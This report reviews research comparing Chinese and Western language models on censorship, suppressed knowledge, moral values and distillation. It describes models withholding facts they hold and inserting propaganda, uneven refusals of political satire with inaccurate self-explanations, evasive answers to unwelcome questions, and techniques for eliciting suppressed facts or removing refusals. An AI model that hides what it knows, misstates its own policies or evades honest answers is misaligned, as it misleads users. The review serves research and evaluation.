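| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The subject of a question affected censorship more than the country involved. Questions about food, geography or education did not lead to censorship, while questions about human rights or protests did, whether or not the country was friendly to China. Across all 40 questions in English, only about one answer in ten scored 2 or 3. Taiwan was the exception, with 81% of answers showing significant censorship. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

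CEIAS did not test any Western models, so its results cannot show how much more often Chinese models do this. The researcher also asked each question only once in each language, through a service that passes requests to different hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. But many of the diverted answers contained the same official phrases, such as "community with a shared future for mankind", which a Western model would be unlikely to produce by chance in an answer about Estonian politics.

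Sarah Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes three European assessments that also found that Chinese models' content controls extend well beyond China's domestic politics. In one, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek concealed key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonian security.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that Chinese models refused less often when a request concerned another country. The two studies measured different things, and a model can answer a question about Estonia while still repeating Beijing's slogans.

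Origin seems to matter much less on questions where Beijing has no set answer. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios and recorded how aggressively they responded. DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini and a small Llama model, and all four were more hawkish than GPT-4o. GPT-4o would therefore give a more useful second opinion on DeepSeek's crisis advice than Gemini would, although both are American.

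### American models also refuse political criticism

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions about speech on its platforms, tested whether AI models treat criticism of all governments alike. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten models from six companies, only one of them Chinese. In March 2026 the Board asked the models, in English and from an Australian internet address, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. These were from five places that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

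On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. That average conceals very different results:

| Model | Freer countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
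| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models are not outliers here. Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more often, and Google's two models differed more from each other than Gemini 3 Pro did from DeepSeek. But the test conditions probably favored DeepSeek. The Board ran the models in English, mostly on American servers, with the hosts' safety filters turned off, and other audits found that Chinese models censored least under similar conditions. The figures also combine China with four other restrictive countries.

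The Board could not determine why the models refused. User safety is a plausible reason, since someone who hands out a protest flyer against the Thai king could go to prison, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch. But models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's responses stated that it would not make protest flyers against any political leader, yet it produced all five that the Board requested against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi.

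Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer countries. Concern for the user's safety doesn't easily explain this gap, because people in Taiwan can mock their leaders freely. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject, though the test can't show whether that came from Chinese text, Western text or Anthropic's post-training.

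When asked for a political opinion, however, models from both groups of countries refused 41% of the time, and DeepSeek, Grok and Llama almost never refused. Willingness to give opinions seems to depend more on each company's policy than on its home country.

Two other tests suggest that most Western models do not give China special protection. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models to help with 50 true claims that are critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten were nearly as willing to help with these as with other political claims. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the Claude models in the Board's test, was more willing to help with the claims about China (83%) than with the others (70%). *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found only one Western model, Amazon's Nova, that was much more restrictive about subjects sensitive to the Communist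 Party than about comparable Western subjects.

*InfoOps Bench* also reports that models from two Chinese companies showed low willingness to help with political claims, and it attributes part of this to censorship rather than to caution about disinformation. A safety test that counts every refusal as a good result would therefore reward a Chinese model for refusing to state a fact.

American models differ widely, so switching to one may not get around a Chinese model's refusal. A person who asked DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Sonnet 4 for a flyer criticizing Xi could easily have received two refusals, while Grok 4 Fast would have written it.

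## Do Chinese models lack the censored knowledge or withhold it?

Chinese models seem to hold most of the well-known facts they won't state. Researchers have tested this mainly on famous subjects, such as the 1989 crackdown and the detention of Uyghurs. There is much less evidence about local events that censors suppressed before many people had written about them.

A fact missing from the pretraining text leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, which can cause mistakes on related questions that aren't censored. If post-training or a product filter only suppresses the fact, a Chinese model has learned much the same things as its Western counterpart and will probably make similar mistakes on other subjects.

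### What each explanation predicts

A model holds a fact, in the sense that matters here, if some way of asking produces the fact more often than guessing would. The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the model or the question:

| Test | Fact missing from pretraining | Fact suppressed in post-training | Fact blocked by a product filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Can't give the fact | Can give it | Can give it |
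| Question in English instead of Chinese | No better | Often better, if post-training concentrated on Chinese | Often better, if the filter mostly lists Chinese words |
| Downloaded instead of hosted version | No better | No better | Gives the fact |
| Model retrained on unrelated subjects | No better | Often better | No change, since the downloaded model already gives the fact |

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is the weakest test. The model might do better in English without suppressing anything if a fact is missing from only the Chinese part of its pretraining text. Retraining a model on the censored subjects is also a poor test, because it can teach the model facts it didn't already know.

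### Hosted and downloaded versions

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for product filters in five chatbots, from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In March 2025 they asked each one 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and read the data passing between the service and the user's browser. They found filters on the question, the web search and the answer. Some answer filters acted so late that a nearly complete answer had already reached the user's computer.

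Those services had clearly generated an answer before hiding it. But the team had left web search on, so the model may have been summarizing pages it had just found instead of giving facts from its training.

A downloaded model has no product filter, so any remaining censorship must be in its weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China to 97% of them and refused to answer the rest.

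These answers can't have come from a product filter, but they don't show whether R1 had learned the facts it left out. The team thinks the censorship probably reflects DeepSeek's design choices during training or post-training, so R1 could either lack the facts or withhold them.

Naseh and colleagues believe R1 was the first model to censor in this way when people ran it privately, but an earlier DeepSeek model may have done so already. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Nancy Yu compared Chinese chatbots in early 2024 with versions of the same models on Hugging Face, outside the companies' filters. DeepSeek's model took the government's side in both places. Alibaba's and Baichuan's gave more liberal answers on Hugging Face, but they also changed their answers when Yu repeated a question, so this small test is only weak evidence about them.

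*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from a case study of R1 that the model's censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a closed model's censorship comes from its weights or its filter, because they see only the combined result.

Comparing answers across languages provides some further evidence of withholding. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, GLM-Z1, a downloadable model from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused 3 of 16 questions in Chinese, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, though it plainly held facts about these subjects. Pan and Xu found a smaller effect of language in most of the models they tested, which would fit post-training that covers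 both languages.

### Adding and removing censorship

DeepSeek also made and released a version of R1 by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that this version refused questions about protests, human rights and China's political system that the original Llama answered. Meta did the pretraining, so DeepSeek's later training must have produced the refusals. Post-training can therefore censor a model that has already learned the facts, though other Chinese models may have come to censor in different ways.

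In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of the full R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. In its description of the model, *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing it on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, with human raters and AI judges looking for evasive answers. It also reports that the retrained model matched the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Rager and colleagues studied a smaller version of the retrained model, which described the 1989 protests as a pro-democracy movement led mainly by students, intellectuals and workers.

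R1 1776 is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. eWeek reports that Perplexity identified the sensitive subjects and trained the model on them. *R1 1776*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, gives figures of about 300 subjects and 40,000 user prompts. That is more than 130 prompts per subject, easily enough to teach the main facts. The unchanged mathematics scores are more useful here, because they suggest that a model can lose its political censorship without much change in how it handles other problems.

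Rager and colleagues also tested a compressed copy of the smaller R1 1776, which stored the weights with less precision to make it less expensive to run. It refused questions on ten groups of subjects that the uncompressed version answered. Perplexity's own service had been running a compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025. Rounding a model's weights can't teach it what the Chinese government wants to hide, so Perplexity's training must have overridden the tendency to refuse without removing it.

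### Retraining on unrelated subjects

The best evidence that Chinese models withhold facts comes from an experiment that taught them nothing about the censored subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) began with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept 90 that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered badly. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, checked these with a second model and counted how many the Chinese models could give.

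Given ten attempts at each question, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B gave 26% of the facts. After researchers trained it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The extra facts must have been in the model already, since the new training examples didn't contain them. Examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than those written by a Western model, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from a Western model passing on its knowledge through the examples it wrote.

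The models could also recognize many of their own falsehoods. When the team showed a Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, the model separated truthful from untruthful ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that lacked the facts would have had trouble doing this. Three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, gave many more correct facts without retraining when the team changed how it asked.

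The 73% is probably too high for censored facts in general. Every fact came from GPT-4.1-mini, so a Western model knew all of them, and the team preferred questions that the Chinese models sometimes got right. The remaining 27% may include facts the model was still withholding and details that any model of its size would fail to learn.

A fact that a model withholds can have the same effect on a user as one it lacks, unless the user knows what to ask or another model supplies it. In *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a forum post about related work, one of the researchers tried to learn about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, entirely from a Qwen3 model. He came away believing that it was a small group whose members the courts had punished for fraud and incitement. According to the post, the movement had tens of millions of followers, and international investigations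 documented torture and deaths in custody. A related model did describe such allegations when asked differently.

### Facts in the visible reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might reveal facts that the answer leaves out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects taken from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. The service returned an error or a blank for 12 of them. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the answer contained none. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison subjects, which included the Suez Canal blockage and the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

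But the keywords came from the user's question, so R1's reasoning could include them just by restating it. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, and compared V3's answer with R1's. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact". This fits suppression, though V3 could have added the words itself.

On historical subjects, R1's answers stayed close to its reasoning even though about a quarter of the prompts led to censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have drifted from the question because of a filter in the underlying model, a bias in its training data or both. If biased data was the cause, R1 may lack some historical facts rather than withhold them.

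For many censored questions, the models show no reasoning. None of the 10,030 censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected included any. Rager and colleagues found that in 96% of refusals by the Llama-based version of R1, the reasoning ended as soon as it began.

### What researchers find inside the models

A model converts each question into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that in nine models, a simple classifier could use these numbers to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly. The same method also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even separated questions by randomly assigned labels. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model holds censored facts.

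Removing the pattern associated with political sensitivity from a model is a better test of whether it has the censored knowledge. The author did this to four models, and three of them then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. But the number of fully accurate answers from these three rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. One of the three was a Microsoft model, so the result is weaker evidence about Chinese models than the paper's summary suggests.

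The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but started naming the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Only 1% of its answers were accurate. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* argues that the change damaged the model's knowledge of these events along with its tendency to refuse. This seems more likely than that the model never had the knowledge, since Casademunt and colleagues found many suppressed facts in other Qwen3 models.

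*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. It describes adjusting the base version so that its internal activity matched the post-trained version's on harmless questions. The match carried over to other subjects but failed sharply on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure produced no such failure in Meta's Llama 2. Post-training seems to have specifically changed how Qwen handles these political subjects, though the comparison doesn't show which facts the base version held.

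*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A model could have such a feature whether or not it had learned the facts that contradict those positions.

The narrowness of some refusals is better evidence of withholding. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports a test that asked a model eight questions in each of 15 political categories. The model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. If a lack of training text caused the refusals, Tiananmen should have been among the subjects least likely to be refused, because people have written so much about it in English.

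Liu and colleagues found that models refused more often when a request concerned China. This also suggests withholding, since a model doesn't need censored facts to help plan a rally. The team doesn't claim to know which stage of development caused the extra refusals.

### Events that censors erased early

Chinese models probably do lack some censored facts. Pan and Xu argue that the models have gaps in their knowledge because decades of censorship have left little in Chinese corpora about protests and other collective action. They also note that a completely inaccurate answer can come from sparse knowledge as well as from filtering. Either could explain why one model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

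The researchers who studied Falun Gong had trouble telling whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lacked knowledge or withheld it when they asked about an attack in Zhuhai in November 2024, in which a driver killed 35 people. The model's first answer was that there was no credible report of an attack. It then described one, but gave the wrong month and added a stabbing. In a new conversation it gave the correct date and death toll, but maintained that no court had announced what happened to the driver. The researchers gave up, assuming the model lacked the information. Later, an AI agent questioning the same model got it to give the driver's name and report his death sentence and his execution in January 2025.

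Foreign newspapers covered the Zhuhai attack, and Chinese officials announced the death toll, so there was plenty of text to train Kimi on. A smaller event might leave almost none. Suppose workers in a county town protest over unpaid wages, a few hundred people post about it on WeChat, and censors delete the posts within hours. If no foreign reporter hears of it, neither Chinese nor Western developers will have much text about it in any language. If a user asked about the protest, both Chinese and Western models might well answer that they have no information about it.

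Tests of censored knowledge tend to overlook cases like this, because researchers need a surviving record to write a question. Qiu et al. and Naseh et al. both drew on China Digital Times, an organization outside the censors' reach that saves deleted articles. Its archive covers many obscure events, but only those for which someone saved a record. Researchers could look for real gaps by mixing questions about poorly documented events with questions about invented ones. If a model responds to both in the same way, however researchers ask, it probably lacks the facts about the real events.

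### What Chinese models withhold and what they lack

Chinese models mostly withhold, rather than lack, facts that many people outside China have written about, such as the killings in Beijing in 1989, the persecution of Falun Gong and the camps in Xinjiang, because a developer that trains on a large part of the English web can hardly avoid including them in the training data. Chinese and Western models have learned many of the same facts, but a Western model is useful on these subjects because it will usually state what a Chinese model won't.

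Chinese models are most likely to lack local, poorly recorded facts, such as a strike at one factory or the names of people the police held for a few days. Western models usually lack them too. Chinese models probably have some of the minor details of famous events, with larger models having more.

Later models could lack some of the facts that current ones withhold. A company that thoroughly screened its English text, as the November 2025 standards require, would remove many of the accounts from which its models now learn about 1989. Casademunt and colleagues still found suppressed facts in Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026, but the company had probably collected most of that model's training text before the standards took effect.

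## Do the models hold different moral and social values?

Researchers find that Chinese and Western models give similar answers to most moral and social questions, and that both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. The main exceptions are politics and a few related subjects. A Chinese model that won't discuss the 1989 crackdown may still give much the same advice as an American one about a cheating spouse or a dishonest colleague. But much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which are a poor guide to what a model does when it has to make a decision.

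### Twenty models take two surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that ten Chinese and ten American models gave to two surveys with those of thousands of people in both countries.

In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. The statements cover care for others, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity, and one is about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The study used answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. It also used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in which people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. Those answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

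The team compared people with models using cosine similarity, which treats each set of answers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question and measures the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The team first adjusted for each respondent's average rating, so a person who rates everything highly can still match a model with the same priorities.

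On both surveys, the models' answers were closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap differed by only 0.03 between the Chinese and American models (about 0.285 and 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and a model's country of origin had no detectable effect on it.

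A few subjects account for much of the gap. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans rated care for others highest, while the Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. The models and the Americans also found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. Chinese text and state content rules do not easily explain that difference.

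The moral questionnaire doesn't separate Chinese and American people well, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Five of the 20 models always refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the 0.30 figure covers only the other 15.

The team also asked the questions in both languages and told the models that they were Chinese or American. The table shows how much a model's similarity to a group of respondents rose when each factor matched the respondents' country.

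| Factor that matched | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Nationality given to the model | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

These effects are small next to a gap of 0.30. A model answering the World Values Survey in Chinese, as a Chinese person, would still be roughly 0.22 closer to the American respondents. But language and nationality each mattered about four or five times as much as the model's country of origin. Changing the language or nationality in the prompt would therefore alter the moral views a model expresses more than switching to a model from the other country would.

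Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because the companies keep their training data secret. They suspect the large share of English on the web, distillation, and shared post-training methods.

### Other surveys agree only in part

The psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey describes national cultures along dimensions such as how readily people accept hierarchy and how freely they indulge themselves. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that two DeepSeek models and GPT-5 answered it much like Americans. Prompting them in Chinese or telling them to answer as a Chinese person did not bring their answers close to those of Chinese respondents. The same methods did work on two other American models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

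*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) infers a model's place on Hofstede's dimensions from how it judges statements made in debates. By this measure, Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek was closer to the United States on hierarchy and scored highest of all the models on indulgence, perhaps because the company had international users in mind. Haslett and colleagues, however, found that Qwen leaned towards American values, like the other models they tested, so the result seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

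Some earlier work did find a clear national divide. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) reports how four models chose between actions in 472 Chinese-language scenarios. Baidu's Ernie and ChatGLM leaned towards collectivist choices, while ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards individualist ones. With only two models on each side, the divide could reflect differences between companies rather than countries. Haslett and colleagues also point out that the study's only human comparison was with 30 Chinese university students, whom it treated as stand-ins for Westerners.

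*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives an anecdote in which R1's answer depended on the language of the question. When asked in Chinese how to receive blessings from one's elders, R1 followed Chinese customs, while in English it described the customs of several cultures. But it also followed Indian traditions when asked in Hindi, so its answers may just reflect what the user probably wanted to know.

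### Choosing between two defensible options

Dilemmas in which people could defend either choice can show which of two values a model puts first. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese and Western models have the same preferences in these "right against right" dilemmas. Its data come from *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

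In one of the 1,730 dilemmas, a woman who learns that her brother is cheating on his wife must choose between keeping his secret and urging him to confess. Yuan and colleagues put each dilemma to the models in four ways and counted only those in which a model made the same choice every time. On average, the models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of these cases, long-term over short-term benefits in 84%, the community over the individual in 72% and mercy over justice in 68%.

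The preference for community doesn't fit the idea that Western models are individualist. But only 11 models were consistent enough to include, and only two, Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B, were Chinese. Two American models wrote the dilemmas, which may have favored the choices American models tend to make.

The researchers then added a bad outcome to the option a model had chosen and a good outcome to the other. Size mattered more than country of origin in this test. Qwen2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each changed their choice in only 9% to 10% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B did so in 32%.

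Liu, Gu and colleagues add that models agreed less about authority as a dilemma grew more serious, but stayed consistent about care. The stability of a model's values didn't depend on its country of origin either. Claude and Zhipu's GLM-4-Air had fairly stable values, while Llama and DeepSeek did not.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) offers better evidence of a national difference. It compares DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The models rated how acceptable various actions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some dilemmas involved institutions, such as whether to pay an official informally for a permit, and others were private, such as whether to deceive a friend. The table gives the average ratings from the first of two studies.

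| Type of dilemma | DeepSeek | Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Private, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |

DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models about institutions and more lenient about private life. The second study replicated only the strictness. In its Mandarin institutional dilemmas, a randomly chosen Western rating was more permissive than a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating about 58% of the time, counting ties as half.

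Powdthavee attributes the strictness to political moderation, since the institutional dilemmas involve corruption, civil disobedience and whistleblowing. That seems plausible, because the difference was much smaller in English and absent from the private dilemmas in the second study. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese model tested, so the cause could be specific to that company.

### Rules based on China's official values

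Some Chinese researchers want to give models more distinctively Chinese values. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 257,609 short moral rules, originally called the Chinese Values Corpus. Each rule pairs an action with a judgment of it. The team organized the rules under the 12 "core socialist values", which include patriotism, civility and the rule of law.

The rules in this corpus of Chinese values come from sources such as the party newspaper *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. But about 27% of the initial set came from two Western, English-language collections of everyday norms, after Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had filtered out norms that didn't fit the framework.

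To see whether models shared these values, the team looked for subjects on which a Chinese rule conflicted with one from the English-language collections. They built 170 scenarios, each with an option based on the Chinese rule, one based on the English-language rule and one distractor. The table shows how often, on average, each group chose the option based on the Chinese rule. The groups were three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, ByteDance's Doubao and Qwen2.5), four American ones (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) and five Chinese volunteers.

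| Subject | Chinese models | American models | Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 84% | 37% | 86% |
| Surrogacy | 89% | 59% | 96% |
| Prejudice | 91% | 79% | 80% |
| Firearms | 91% | 83% | 98% |
| Suicide | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Drugs | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The large gap on politics is expected, given state content rules. Surrogacy is more interesting because it is a social question, and all three Chinese models chose the Chinese rule more often than any of the American models did. The gaps on prejudice and firearms come mostly from Claude, which chose the Chinese rule only 56% and 55% of the time. Llama and GPT-4o were close to the Chinese models on both.

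The test probably overstates how often the two groups would disagree in ordinary use, because its rules were selected to conflict. Even with these rules, the American models nearly always chose the Chinese rule on drugs and suicide. Qwen2.5 wrote the scenarios, which may have made Chinese models more likely to choose the Chinese option.

Wu and colleagues also generated dilemmas by pairing conflicting rules. In 65% of nearly 11,000 dilemmas, at least two of 17 models made different choices. This is less disagreement than it sounds, because a dilemma counts even if only one model differs from the other 16.

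The corpus can also change a model's values. Training on 5,000 examples based on the rules raised the score of Qwen3-8B on a Chinese test of moral judgment from 81.5% to 86.1%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 62.9% to 66.0%. A Chinese developer that wanted a more distinctive model could therefore start with post-training, without changing the pretraining text. The resemblance between current Chinese and Western models may not last if regulators or customers start asking for something different.

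### Do questionnaire answers predict a model's choices?

Models' stated values often differ from their behavior, as people's do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models with a questionnaire and a set of practical dilemmas.

The questionnaire has 40 short descriptions of people and measures ten values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. For the dilemmas, the team collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote possible responses, each expressing one of the ten values, and the models chose from four at a time. In one case, a mother complains that her former partner is about to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. She could insist on her rights as a parent, propose a meeting, focus on the child's enjoyment or remind him of their family traditions.

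A model's questionnaire answers predicted its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for a group of American volunteers. Haslett and colleagues' survey results may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model would give. But the models' choices were even more alike than their questionnaire answers. The correlation between the choices of any two models was at least 0.99, whichever countries they came from.

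That figure needs careful reading because Huang and colleagues reduced each model's choices to ten numbers, which show how often it picked each value across all the dilemmas. Two models could choose differently in many cases and still have nearly the same totals. Some options are also better advice than others. Most sensible advisers would tell the mother to propose a meeting, whatever they thought about tradition or security.

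The volunteers' average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that the dilemmas mostly measure common sense. Individual volunteers varied far more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000, so some of that variation is noise.

The models responded to the dilemmas only in English. The team repeated the questionnaire in Chinese, and each model's answers correlated with its English ones at 0.95 or higher. Nobody has shown that the models' choices in the dilemmas are as consistent across the two languages.

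Questionnaire results are also sensitive to small changes in wording. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores nearly four times as much as it changed their choices in the dilemmas. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that moral test results don't necessarily reflect stable beliefs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from what they choose in a detailed situation.

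### Do preferences converge as models improve?

Chinese and Western models may grow more alike as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. In their method, every outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

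P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The chance is 50% if the two outcomes have the same average value, and it rises towards 100% as x's average value increases relative to the other's.

The more capable two models were, the more similar their values. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because developers pretrain on overlapping text, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the English web text that Chinese and Western developers share would make their models' preferences more alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds that highly capable models cluster around one set of values, while smaller or less mature ones vary more.

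In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models, five of them Chinese, chose between two tasks and then had to start work on the one they had picked. Unlike a stated preference about a parrot, each choice determined what the model had to do next. When the tasks involved answering different types of question, the models' preferences were similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. For tasks from different industries, the typical correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the preferences of a few pairs of models had almost nothing in common.

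The models differed most when the researchers gave them free time and tools such as web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and DeepSeek V3 and the small Llama 3.1 8B often got confused and quit early. When the models could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, and many were about memory or attention. Similarities in what models write may therefore not reliably predict what they do as agents. The study used only English and did not compare the two countries' models as groups.

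All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven. If this carries over to ordinary conversations, cross-checking a Chinese model against an American one would be less useful, because someone with a hopeless business plan might get a tactful evasion from both.

Models differ in how they respond when a user is wrong. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with almost the same reasoning scores could react in opposite ways to a user's false statement, and attributed this to their developers' design choices. A model that corrects false statements is a useful check on one that accepts them, even if both come from the same country.

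## What else do Chinese and Western models share?

Even if Chinese and Western developers trained on entirely separate web text, their models would still have much in common. American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on millions of answers from models such as Anthropic's Claude. Both groups use many of the same published methods, and some Western products run on Chinese models. Export controls and limits on access separate the two groups, but through most of 2026 they seem to have had less effect than these connections.

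### How distillation passes on a model's habits

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on answers from another, called the teacher. The student learns whatever the answers have in common, such as their layout, length, hedging and refusals. A developer who owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, but a Chinese company using an American chatbot normally sees only the text.

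The teacher can also score the student's answers, and training can then reward the student for producing the kind of answers the teacher scores highly. If Claude regularly overlooked a certain kind of software bug, a student graded by Claude would not be penalized for writing that bug, and Claude would be a poor choice for finding it later.

### The allegations of 2026

Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions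 to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a publication on law and national security.

The numbers then grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June letter to US senators that put Alibaba's total at nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The table shows the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

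| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

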